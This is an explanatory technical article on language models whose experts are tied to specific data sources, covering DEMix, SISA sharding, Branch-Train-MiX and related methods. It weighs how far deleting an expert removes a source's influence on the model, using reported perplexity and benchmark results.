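# Language models with removable experts tied to data sources

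## Experts, data sources and what it means to remove one

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its predictions come from weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts to make the model better at predicting the next word of the training text. That text comes from many sources, such as news sites, code repositories, scientific papers, forums and scanned books. In almost every model now in use, all of it feeds one common set of weights, and nobody can afterwards identify which numbers came from a particular newspaper.

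A few model designs aim to keep data sources separate. Part of the model is divided into blocks of weights, called experts or modules, and each block learns mainly or only from text with a known label, such as its publisher, owner or subject. Whoever runs the model can then switch a block off. DEMix layers brought the idea to language models in 2021, and researchers have published several variants since. The largest models also contain experts, but use them to save computation.

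### Inside one layer

These models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feedforward network. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one. The feedforward network then processes each token's vector separately, multiplying it by a large matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function, and multiplying the result by a second matrix. The layer adds each part's output to that part's input.

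A mixture of experts, or MoE, changes only the feedforward part. Several smaller feedforward networks, the experts, take the place of the single one, and a router picks among them. The router is usually just a matrix W with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the token's vector x gives each expert a score, s = Wx. The k experts with the highest scores process the token, the rest stay idle, and the output is a weighted sum:

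y = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from the token. The router weight gᵢ comes from the softmax function, gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. In the standard form that *RouterInterp* (2026) gives, the model applies the softmax to all the experts' scores and then drops the lower-scoring experts. The MoE from the company Mistral described in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) instead picks the top two experts first, then applies the softmax to only those two scores.

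Here is one token under Mixtral's rule, with four experts, k = 2 and, to keep the arithmetic short, vectors of only two numbers.

| Expert | Router score | Output, if chosen | Weight, all four present | Weight, expert 1 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | (1, −2) | 0.73 | – |
| 2 | 1.0 | (2, 1) | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.5 | (1, 2) | 0 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −1.0 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

With all four experts, the router selects experts 1 and 2, and the output is 0.73 × (1, −2) + 0.27 × (2, 1) = (1.27, −1.19). If we delete expert 1 and its row in the router, the model still runs without further training. Expert 3 moves into the top two, and the output becomes 0.62 × (2, 1) + 0.38 × (1, 2) = (1.62, 1.38).

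Deleting an expert is mechanically easy in any MoE, but it is harder to say what the deletion removes. In an ordinary MoE, the router and the experts learn together, and the router assigns each token by its scores, regardless of which document the token came from. *RouterInterp* notes that such models tend to collapse onto a few experts if left alone, so developers add a load-balancing penalty that spreads the tokens about evenly. Expert 1 ends up with some news, some code and some forum posts, and specialises in whatever patterns proved useful in training, which need not match any source. The attention layers have also trained on data from every source.

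### Why one source cannot be withdrawn

Each training step slightly adjusts the weights in use so that the model better predicts a batch of text. The next batch comes from other sources and changes many of the same weights. A weight may therefore carry the influence of several sources, with no record of what each contributed. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) call this entanglement in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*.

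Logging every weight update and subtracting one source's share would not remove that source's influence, because each later update started from weights the source had already changed. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, gave this as one reason why deletion from a trained network is hard. They also knew of no efficient way to measure how a single training example had changed the weights of a deep network. And because batches arrive in random order, two runs on identical data end with different weights, so there is no one correct set to go back to.

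Developers therefore have to choose their sources before training. The reliable way to remove a source later is to train a new model without it, which is often prohibitively expensive. Post-hoc unlearning, which alters the finished weights, is cheaper, but Ghosal and colleagues point to two recurring failures. The changes damage related knowledge, and a little further training can bring the deleted material back.

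### Three things people call removal

A publisher, a safety team and a privacy officer may all ask a developer to "remove" something and mean quite different things by it.

Erasing a source's influence means bringing the model to a state it could have reached without training on that source. Erasing a capability means making the model unable to do something, such as explain how to make a toxin, regardless of which text the ability came from. Blocking an output means keeping certain text from reaching the user, regardless of what the weights contain.

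Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" means. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose using "untraining" for erasing the influence of given examples and "unlearning" for erasing a whole concept or behaviour. Two months later, in *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) proposed reserving "unlearning" for erasing the influence of given examples, which is nearly the reverse. Both groups agree that the goals are different and that a method can meet one while missing another.

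Ghosal and colleagues imagine a New York Times investigation into a company's environmental violations, which the newspaper later wants removed from the model. If the developer retrains from scratch without the article, the most thorough option, the new model cannot recall the names of whistleblowers that only this article printed. It still has the general facts about environmental law, which it learned from other texts. But other papers would likely have picked up the story the next morning. If they repeated its main findings and quoted two of its paragraphs, the retrained model can state those findings and may reproduce the quoted lines. The article itself then has no influence on the model, but the model can still output much of what the newspaper wanted removed.

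*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) bases its argument on this gap. One of its examples is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still produce something very like Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs that show him.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured how often models still recite passages that have been deleted from their training data. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages whose second half the models could recite when given the first half. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models still recited up to 40 percent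 of the passages. Their strictest filter, which cut any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a collected passage, reduced this to about 1 percent but also removed roughly 31 percent of the training text.

The 40 percent figure probably overstates the problem for original journalism. Many of the surviving passages that Liu and colleagues print are website boilerplate, which exists in thousands of near-copies, and the passages that got past the harshest filter were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Still, it is hard to dispute that text survives the deletion of any one copy when variants of it exist elsewhere.

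Capabilities are even harder to remove, because they seldom come from one identifiable set of documents. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. A model could therefore still derive them after the obviously dangerous papers were deleted, and deleting all of chemistry would remove far more than anyone wanted. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a toy dataset of shapes. A model retrained without two circles and a star still recognises circles, because plenty of others remain in the data, but it fails on the star, which had few others like it. Erasing the influence of a set of examples also erases a capability only if the set contains every training example of that capability. This condition is hard to meet for removable experts, since deleting a virology module removes virology only if the rest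 of the training text contains hardly any.

Blocking outputs does not remove the data's influence on the model. Yoon and colleagues collect cases in which material supposedly removed from a model reappeared after a paraphrase, a question in another language, a small amount of extra training, or quantization, the routine rounding of weights to save memory. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter outside the model probably has to learn from pictures of Spiderman in order to catch them. Changing the weights also cannot prevent a user from pasting the deleted article into the prompt and asking for a summary.

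Deleting a module can at best remove the influence of the data it was trained on. Sometimes that is all the claimant needs. If someone complains that a developer used their text without consent, it may not matter that the model can still infer similar things from text the developer was free to use. The legal requirements depend on which right is at stake.

### Retraining as the standard, and strict removal

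The usual test of removal compares the altered model with one trained without the removed data. Because training is random, exact removal is defined as producing the same distribution of models as training on only the remaining data. Approximate definitions allow a small distance between the two distributions.

The right score on questions about the removed text is the score the retrained model gets, so a lower score is not always better. The retrained model may well answer some of these questions correctly from other sources. As Yoon and colleagues stress, a model that refuses them all has therefore also missed the standard.

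Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard", the usual name for retraining, in quotation marks because retraining acts directly only on what can be found in the training data, and the new model may still learn the unwanted information from patterns in the rest. They add that retraining is also an awkward basis for comparison, since somebody has to decide whether F includes only the article, or also its syndicated copies or a blog post that summarises it. Each choice produces a different retrained model. Finding the material is also laborious, because training sets tend not to keep their examples sorted by origin.

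Removing a module is strict when none of the remaining weights was ever updated on the removed data. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) makes this a design requirement for a model whose experts are trained separately by different data owners, so taking out an owner's module must guarantee the complete removal of that owner's data. Strictness depends on how the model was trained, so checking it means looking at which weights were free to change during training on that data. Behavioural tests cannot establish it, because a model may match one retrained without the data on every question tested even though some shared weights changed slightly when it was trained on that data.

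Exact removal guarantees less than it may seem to, because it is defined relative to a particular training procedure. If every other module was trained without any contact with the source, removing the source's expert leaves the model that the same modular procedure would have produced without that source. An ordinary model trained on the same remaining text in one pool might be a good deal better.

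### Sharded training, the earlier version of the idea

Bourtoule and colleagues had already measured that trade-off for image and data classifiers. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), splits the training data at random into disjoint shards and trains a separate model on each, without sharing updates between models. Each model trains on its shard one slice at a time, and the system saves a copy of the weights before adding each new slice. To make a prediction, the system takes a vote across all the models. When someone withdraws a record, only the model for that record's shard needs retraining, starting from the last copy saved before the record was added.

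With S shards and R slices, a single deletion can be up to S(R+1)/2 times faster than full retraining. For the 20 shards and 50 slices of the main experiments, that would be 510 times. The measured speedups were far smaller because even a handful of requests soon affects many of the shards. Eight deletions from a set of shopping records were 4.63 times faster, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs were 2.45 times faster, with less than two percentage points of accuracy lost. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection with a thousand categories, the speedup for 39 deletions was only 1.36 times, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. A model trained on a twentieth of a hard dataset is weak, and voting did not make up for it. Starting each model from an already trained network cut the loss to about two points.

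SISA splits training data into random shards that mix data from many sources, so removing some of it means retraining the affected model. Removable experts are instead each trained on a single source, so deleting an expert removes its source without retraining. This requires someone to know the sources in advance and sort the text by them.

For SISA, Bourtoule and colleagues tried training a controller to choose which models to rely on for a given input. They dropped it because the gain was modest and the controller would itself need retraining whenever someone withdrew data it had trained on. A router is the same kind of controller, so if it trained on every source, deleting an expert and its row leaves the other rows still shaped by the removed text.

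### Three questions for every design

Whether removal is strict depends on which weights the source changed during training. The weights to check include those in the router, the attention layers and the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), as well as the experts.

Removing a module may erase only the facts that its source alone supplied. It may also weaken the model on related subjects, or it may change little because the shared weights retain much of the source's content. Only a comparison with a model retrained without that source can show whether the removal was clean, excessive or incomplete, and training this second model takes so much compute that many experiments omit the comparison.

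A model trained on text in separate compartments cannot learn everything it would have learned from all the text together. The separation may lower accuracy or require more computation or a larger model. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points, and using a shared starting network reduced that loss.

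## DEMix layers: one expert for each source of text

*DEMIX Layers* by Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) introduced the first language model with a separate expert for each source. The name is short for domain expert mixture. Gururangan and colleagues call ordinary training, which does not separate sources, "dense". They wanted a model whose operator could later shut off part of the training data, such as hate speech, or add a new kind of text without making the model worse at what it already did well. They were inspired partly by multilingual models, some of which reserve weights for particular languages.

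### Eight sources and eight experts

The DEMix training data contains 73.8 billion words of mostly English text from eight sources: newswire sentences, computer science papers, medical papers, US court opinions, web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. Each document is labeled by the dataset it came from. These labels are coarse. About 35 million news articles share one label and therefore one expert, so deleting an expert can't remove just one newspaper from the model.

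Each layer has eight feedforward networks, all as large as the single network they replace. No router learns to choose among them. For a training document with label d, the weight of expert j is fixed in advance:

gⱼ = 1 if j = d, and 0 otherwise

Every token of a court opinion, even "the", therefore goes through the legal expert in every layer. All sources share the attention layers and the embeddings.

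During training, each graphics processor (GPU) works on one source and holds the shared weights plus that source's expert. A GPU working on court opinions runs a batch of them through the shared attention and the legal expert, layer by layer, compares the predictions with the actual next tokens, and computes corrections for both sets of weights. The GPUs working on court opinions then average their corrections to the legal expert, and the GPUs for all eight sources average their corrections to the shared weights. So a court opinion never changes the medical expert, but it does change the attention layers that the medical expert relies on.

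Every source gets the same number of GPUs, so the experts train on equal amounts of text and need no load-balancing penalty. Training takes about as much computation as training a dense model, because only one expert per layer processes each token. However, a DEMix model needs more memory. One that uses 125 million weights per token has 512 million in total, and one that uses 1.3 billion has 7 billion.

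### Text without a label

A user's prompt has no label, and it may resemble several sources at once. DEMix then makes a prediction with each expert in turn and averages the predictions, giving more weight to the experts that have predicted the text well so far. If D stands for the unknown source, the probability of the next token xₜ after the earlier tokens x<t is

p(xₜ | x<t) = Σⱼ p(xₜ | x<t, D = j) · p(D = j | x<t)

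The first factor is the model's prediction with expert j switched on. The second is the probability that the text comes from source j, which follows from Bayes' rule:

p(D = j | x<t) = p(x<t | D = j) · p(D = j) / Σₖ p(x<t | D = k) · p(D = k)

Here p(D = j) is the prior probability that the text comes from source j, before any of it is read, and p(x<t | D = j) is the product of the probabilities that expert j gave to the tokens so far.

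Suppose there are only two experts, medical and news, with equal priors. The text so far is "severe acute respiratory", and each word is one token. The numbers are invented.

| | Medical expert | News expert |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "severe" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of "acute" | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "respiratory" | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Probability that the text is from this source | 0.91 | 0.09 |
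| Probability of "syndrome" as the next word | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The mixed prediction for "syndrome" is 0.91 × 0.30 + 0.09 × 0.08 = 0.28. If that word comes next, the medical probability rises to 0.97. With a prior of 0.8 for news and 0.2 for medical text, the medical probability after three words would have been 0.71 and the prediction 0.24.

Deleting the medical expert removes its column. The news expert then gets all the weight, and the predicted probability of "syndrome" drops to 0.08. DEMix gets its mixing weights from this calculation, not from a trained router that could retain information from the medical papers.

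Gururangan and colleagues tried three priors. One treats all sources as equally likely, and another keeps a running average of the source probabilities as the model processes text. The third, a cached prior, performed best. The model estimates it beforehand from about 100,000 tokens of similar text and then holds it fixed. With the running average, the largest model assigned Reddit comments a probability of about 80 percent for Reddit, 11 percent for web pages and 8 percent for news, so even the training sources overlapped.

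### Accuracy compared with dense training

The experiments measure perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Each model trained for about 48 hours, and models compared at the same size used the same number of GPUs. The table gives averages over the eight training sources, and its column headings give the number of weights per GPU, roughly the number that process each token.

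| Model | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20.6 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 13.8 |
| Dense, equal text from each source | 19.9 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Same, with a source label before the text | 19.2 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 13.4 |
| DEMix, using only the source's own expert | 18.4 | 15.5 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| DEMix, mixing experts with a cached prior | 17.8 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 13.4 |

DEMix with mixing beats the dense model by 14 percent at the smallest size but by only 3 percent at the largest. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the narrowing gap to bigger dense models being better at fitting all the sources at once. At 1.3 billion parameters, a dense model with a source label at the start of the text does as well as DEMix, without the extra weights or several predictions per token.

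Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, trained DEMix again and compared it with a dense model that saw equal text from each source. This time DEMix's advantage was about 8 percent at the three smaller sizes and 3.5 percent at the largest. They also trained the smallest models with eight different random seeds, and DEMix's perplexity on the training sources had a standard deviation of 0.82. The original comparison used only one run per model. If large models vary by a similar amount, the gap of 0.4 at 1.3 billion parameters could be due to chance. Neither paper tests models beyond that size, but the trend gives little reason to expect DEMix to improve accuracy in much larger ones.

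The averages also hide large differences between sources. These are the results at 1.3 billion:

| Source | Billions of words | Dense | DEMix, own expert | DEMix, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire sentences | 0.7 | 11.8 | 11.5 | 11.3 |
| Computer science papers | 4.5 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 12.1 |
| Court opinions | 10.5 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Medical papers | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| Web pages (WebText) | 6.5 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
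| News articles (RealNews) | 15 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 13.1 |
| Reddit comments | 25 | 28.4 | 30.6 | 28.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.1 | 14.0 | 12.6 | 12.5 |

DEMix does worse than the dense model on WebText and RealNews, even with mixing. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that these sources are varied and overlap with the others, so a model predicts them better when it is trained on all the sources together. The experts for these two sources also did comparatively well on other sources' text, which fits this explanation. RealNews makes up a fifth of the words, and the dense model here did not balance its sources, so it was probably trained on more news than DEMix was. This may be a second reason for the RealNews result, but it cannot explain the WebText result, because WebText makes up only 9 percent of the words and got an eighth of DEMix's training.

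Mixing helped more on text from eight sources absent from training, including tweets, computer code and contracts. At the smallest size, DEMix had a perplexity of 21.4, compared with 25.9 for the dense model. At the largest size, DEMix had a perplexity of 17.0, compared with 17.8 for the dense model and 17.1 for the dense model with balanced sources, so the advantage again nearly disappeared.

In the conference version of the paper, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2022) added a comparison with GShard, an MoE whose router learns to send each token to two experts. At the largest size, GShard was better on the training sources, at 12.7 against DEMix's 13.4, and slightly worse on unfamiliar ones, at 17.2 against 17.0. It also had 52.5 billion weights to DEMix's 7 billion, and used more computation per training step. The researchers found that smaller GShard models spread text from each source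 across nearly all their experts, so deleting one expert would not target a particular source.

### Removing an expert

The removal test used the smallest model. For each source, Gururangan and colleagues measured perplexity on that source's text with all eight experts, with the source's expert switched off, and with a DEMix model retrained from scratch without the source.

| Source | All experts | Its expert removed | Retrained without it |
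|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire sentences | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Reddit comments | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 |
| Amazon reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Average | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

(The first average differs slightly from the 17.8 in the main results, and the paper gives no reason.)

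Switching off an expert is meant to raise the model's perplexity to that of the retrained model. On average, it raises perplexity by 10.3 points, which is 83 percent of the 12.4-point gap between the full model and the retrained one. Gururangan and colleagues conjecture from this that most of what the model learns about a source ends up in that source's expert.

The average slightly overstates how well the method works, because on web pages and news the model becomes worse than the retrained model. On the other six sources, its performance falls an average of 77 percent of the way to the retrained model's, and on medical papers only 65 percent. A model without its medical expert still predicts medical papers better than one that never trained on them, probably because the shared weights retain some information from those papers.

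The retrained models are also an imperfect standard. The computing cluster allocated GPUs in groups of eight, so the researchers replaced the removed source with out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, which the original model had not been trained on. The books may have improved the retrained model's handling of general prose, which could account for the overshoot on web pages and news.

Perplexity is also an average over a whole source, so a model can become much worse at predicting Reddit in general and still reproduce one often-repeated comment. The test did not measure whether the model could still reproduce memorised passages, or how quickly further training would restore the lost ability.

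Gururangan and colleagues say that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten the source. In the 2022 version, they warn that a model may still produce hateful text after the expert for a hateful source is removed. The attention layers and embeddings were trained on all eight sources, and removing an expert doesn't change them. The published sizes imply that the smallest model uses about 55 million expert weights and about 70 million shared weights to process a token. DEMix therefore doesn't meet the definition of strict removal for any source in its original training.

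One way to close this gap is for the experts to share no parameters. Li and colleagues gave each source its own complete model, but they started all of the models from a common one, so removal is strict only if that common model never trained on the source being removed.

### Adding an expert later

DEMix can also add a new source after training. It uses a sample of the new text to find which existing expert predicts it best. It then copies that expert in every layer and trains the copy on the new source while keeping all other weights frozen. The expert for COVID-19 research papers started as a copy of the medical expert, and the one for the Gutenberg books started as a copy of the expert for web pages.

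Gururangan and colleagues did this for each of the eight unfamiliar sources, training for at most an hour on eight GPUs. With all eight new experts, average perplexity on the new sources fell from 21.4 to 16.0 for the smallest model and from 17.0 to 12.5 for the largest. Perplexity on the original sources stayed the same or fell slightly. The old experts and the shared weights had not changed, so the model kept what it had learned before.

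Dense models given the same extra training on one new source at a time got worse on the original sources, where their perplexity rose by an average of 70 percent at the smallest size and 21 percent at the largest. On average, they improved more on the new sources than the DEMix models did, since all their weights could adapt. But the smallest DEMix model did better on the COVID-19 papers, which closely resemble the medical papers.

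Sources added later can be removed much more completely than the original eight. The shared weights were frozen, as they later were in FlexOlmo, so training on the COVID-19 papers changed only their own expert, and deleting it is strict removal. However, that expert began as a copy of the medical expert. Withdrawing the medical papers would therefore require deleting both experts, and the shared weights would still carry the medical papers' influence.

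### Sources of very different sizes

Gururangan and colleagues assumed that every source had enough text for its expert to train as long as the others. Even the smallest of their eight sources had 700 million words, but a single publisher's archive may be far smaller.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested DEMix on unequal sources while developing a rival method, GRAM. They trained a model of roughly 26 million weights on about two million synthetic children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, each had their own expert, and the other 44 shared one. They measured performance by compute ratio, the fraction of its training compute that an ordinary model needed to match the tested model's loss (average prediction error). A ratio of 1.0 means equal performance.

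DEMix scored 0.25 on the 44 pooled topics and 0.18 on the four separate ones with their experts switched on. GRAM scored 0.94 and 0.95. The small experts were so weak that DEMix did about as well on their topics without them, at 0.26. In one sample, the expert for stories about deadlines kept repeating that time was running out.

Roland and colleagues blame the lack of a shared core, a feedforward block that is active for every source. Every feedforward block in DEMix belongs to one source, so an expert for a single topic must learn basic grammar and vocabulary from that topic's stories alone, even though the large expert next to it learns the same things from the stories on 44 topics.

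This explains the small experts' results better than it explains the score of 0.25 on the pooled topics, whose expert had most of the data. If the test followed DEMix's original recipe and trained every expert equally, the large expert would have received only a fifth of the training, which might account for much of what remains unexplained. The evidence also comes from only one very small model, because this result led Roland and colleagues to leave DEMix out of their larger experiments.

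By contrast, Gururangan and colleagues had found that accuracy fell when they alternated DEMix layers with ordinary shared layers, most of all on the sources whose vocabulary overlapped least with the others. The two findings are compatible. The DEMix sources were large enough for each expert to learn general language by itself, and the alternating design forced all text through some layers that had no experts. In GRAM, the core works beside a small module in the same layer, so the module only has to learn what its source adds.

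## Branch-Train-MiX: experts trained apart, then tuned together

In 2024, researchers at Meta published Branch-Train-MiX (BTX), which trains copies of a model on different subjects and then combines them into one MoE. They designed it to speed up training, not to make experts removable. A large developer could plausibly end up with data-assigned experts this way, although the final joint tuning undoes much of the separation between them.

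### Separate models with averaged predictions

BTX grew out of Branch-Train-Merge, in which Li and colleagues trained a complete model for each source. In ordinary training, all the GPUs exchange corrections after every update, which slows large runs down. Branch-Train-Merge needs all the GPUs to do this only at the start, while a single seed model trains on mixed text. The developer then trains a separate copy of the seed on each source. With models of 1.3 billion weights, the separate copies made 33 percent more updates per second than an ordinary model.

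The system predicts each word by averaging the copies' predictions, using the same Bayesian weights as DEMix. On the eight DEMix sources, the 1.3-billion-weight version had a perplexity of 13.0, compared with 13.7 for DEMix and 14.2 for a dense model. When Li and colleagues divided the text at random instead of by source, perplexity rose to 17.4, so the gain came from specialisation, not just from having more models.

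Li and colleagues tested deletion with models of 125 million weights. One seed was trained on all eight sources, so deleting a copy could not strictly remove its source. Deleting the relevant copy raised average perplexity from 17.2 to 26.6 with this seed, and from 17.7 to 29.6 with a seed trained only on Wikipedia. The three-point difference after deletion gives a rough idea of how much the first seed retained of the deleted source.

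The older method produces a collection of models, whereas post-training adjusts the weights of a single network. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, identify the lack of a single network as the method's main weakness. Li and colleagues could make one by averaging the copies' weights, but an equal average had a perplexity of 18.0, far worse than the dense model. Weighting the average towards the copies that best suited the text lowered the perplexity to 13.4, but each kind of text then needed its own average.

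### Copy, train, mix

BTX starts from Llama-2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights that Meta had already trained on two trillion tokens. It makes three copies and trains them separately, one on 201 billion tokens of math, one on 210 billion tokens of code and one on 42 billion tokens of Wikipedia. These labels describe subjects more than sources, because the math data included some code from GitHub, and the math and Wikipedia data both included some pages from a general web crawl.

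The third step builds one MoE from the three copies and the original Llama-2. In each layer, their four feedforward networks become four experts, and a new router picks two per token by Mixtral's rule. For the attention layers and all other weights, BTX takes a plain average:

W = (W_Llama + W_math + W_code + W_Wikipedia) / 4

Sukhbaatar and colleagues assumed that attention layers specialise less than feedforward networks. Averaging the attention layers seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, because *BAM! Just Like That* (2024) describes a variant that also keeps each copy's attention layers as experts, and this variant beat BTX both on equal data and on equal compute.

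At this point the router is untrained and the parts have not been trained together. The whole model therefore trains on another 80 billion tokens, made up of about 40 percent code, 30 percent math, 10 percent Wikipedia and 19 percent general text like Llama-2's original training data. The finished model has 19.7 billion weights and uses 11.1 billion of them per token.

### Results

The table compares BTX with two other ways of continuing Llama-2's training on the same data. Dense training continues with the one existing network on all the text. Sparse upcycling turns the network into an MoE with four identical copies of each feedforward block and trains them together, so no expert has an assigned subject. The Branch-Train-Merge row uses BTX's four separate models without the final 80 billion tokens of training. The average covers twelve tests, five of them on commonsense and science reasoning.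 MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Math | Code | Knowledge | Reasoning | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 63.3 | 46.1 | 40.7 |
| Dense, same data | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 63.3 | 49.8 | 44.5 |
| Sparse upcycling, same data | 28.1 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 62.3 | 51.1 | 46.3 |
| Branch-Train-Merge, two models per prompt | 21.5 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 61.2 | 44.3 | 43.4 |
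| BTX, two experts per token | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 63.5 | 52.5 | 47.9 |

BTX has the best average, but sparse upcycling does slightly better on math and code. Most of BTX's lead comes from knowledge questions, probably because the upcycled model trained on the specialist text first and got general text only at the end. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained a second upcycled model on the full mixture throughout, with slightly more compute than BTX. It scored 41.3 on knowledge, and its average of 47.3 was 0.6 points behind BTX's, although it processed 252 billion tokens to BTX's 533 billion. So BTX's main advantage is that it processes more text for the same compute, and specializing the experts by subject added little accuracy beyond that.

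Branch-Train-Merge scored well below Llama-2 on knowledge tasks, even though Llama-2 was one of its four models. The version tested chose models by comparing the prompt's vocabulary with each model's training text, and it evidently often passed over the model that could have answered correctly.

No large released model is publicly known to have used BTX, but researchers have taken it up. *MixtureKit* (2025), an open toolkit for building MoEs, includes it, and later papers, such as the FlexOlmo paper by Shi and colleagues, use it as a baseline. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) combined five 7-billion-weight models with BTX, training only the router at the end. The combined model scored 46.7 overall, compared with 49.1 for their own method, and was much weaker on code. They suspect that fully independent models diverge too much to combine well.

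### Why joint tuning ends strict removal

If a developer had to withdraw Wikipedia before the joint stage, it would be fairly simple to discard the Wikipedia copy and average the other three. The only remaining problem would be Llama-2 itself, which was very likely trained on Wikipedia too.

After the joint stage, deleting an expert no longer removes the influence of its data. About 8 billion of the 80 billion tokens in that stage came from Wikipedia, and they changed the attention layers, the embeddings, the router and whichever experts the router chose for them. The load-balancing penalty pushes the router to use all four experts, so in practice every part of the model trains on every subject. Deleting the Wikipedia expert leaves the changes to the other weights in place.

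A developer who had kept the separate copies could repeat the joint stage without Wikipedia. That stage took 23 percent of the compute, or roughly 210 of 926 GPU-days. Repeating it would take far less compute than starting over, but it would still be retraining, much like going back to a saved copy in SISA.

The experts did not need the joint tuning. In shorter trials with 10 billion tokens of joint training and no load balancing, Sukhbaatar and colleagues froze the experts and trained only the other weights. The average score was 34.7, compared with 34.6 when the experts were trained too. Freezing would prevent the math expert from training on Wikipedia text, but the attention layers and the router would still learn from all the text.

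Zhang, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *BTS*, froze the copies and trained only small connecting layers between them. Starting from a seed of 2.7 billion weights, they reached an average of 28.1, compared with 27.4 for the better of two BTX versions. Removing an expert means deleting its copy and retraining the connecting layers, which originally took 15 billion tokens to train. However, every copy processes every token, which takes 11 billion weights instead of 7.2 billion. BTX also did better on math problems in Russian, which draw on two experts at once, with 17.6 percent correct compared with 16.0 percent for BTS. Deleting the code expert would not be strict removal either, because the seed had already trained on that expert's data.

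### Whether disabling an expert still hurts its subject

An expert can fail the test of strict removal and still hold most of the model's skill in a subject. Sukhbaatar and colleagues recorded which experts the router chose, but did not test this by disabling any. Knowledge questions went mostly to the Wikipedia expert and programming tasks to the code expert, but grade-school math problems often went to the code expert and the original Llama-2. *Nexus* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a related method. Each expert received the largest share of its own subject's tokens, though for general web text that share was only 41 percent.

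A model's skill in a subject may not lie in the expert trained on that subject, as the version of BTX without load balancing shows. Its router almost stopped using the code expert and sent most tokens to the math expert. Deleting the code expert would have changed the model very little, yet the model still solved 19.5 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test on which Llama-2 scored 12.8. The math copy had already learned some programming before the mixing step, when it scored 25.0 on HumanEval by itself, not far below the code copy's 31.7. To remove code from such a model, a developer might have to delete the math expert as well.

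The closest thing to a direct test comes from a large ordinary MoE, whose experts had no assigned data. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) describes deleting the experts that were among the most used for one subject and no other. Without its science experts, the model fell from 70.9 to 59.1 on a science exam, and without its math experts it fell from 77.1 to 67.3 on a math competition. Scores on the other subjects moved by less than 2.5 points. Disabling a BTX expert would probably hurt performance on its subject too, but this model kept most of its math ability even without its math experts.

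### Whether the experts need to be pure

Sukhbaatar and colleagues varied the design in the same 10-billion-token trials. The average here covers five tests.

| Version | Grade-school math | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTX | 29.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 |
| No load balancing | 34.6 | 19.5 | 34.6 |
| Each expert split in two, 2 of 8 halves active | 22.0 | 20.1 | 28.0 |
| Each expert split in two, 4 of 8 halves active | 29.6 | 26.8 | 34.5 |
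| Subjects blended within each expert | 13.9 | 17.1 | 22.2 |

Load balancing improved code performance but worsened math performance, leaving the average unchanged. Splitting each expert in half brought no benefit, even when enough halves were active to match the original amount of computation.

Blending was the only change that mixed the subjects. It cut each subject's feedforward network into four pieces and built each new expert from one piece of every subject's network. Scores collapsed, but not necessarily because the subjects were mixed. The cutting also broke up networks that had trained as wholes, and with two of the four blended experts active, a token reached only half of each subject's network. Sparse upcycling is better evidence on whether experts need separate subjects, since its experts never had them and did nearly as well as Branch-Train-MiX's.

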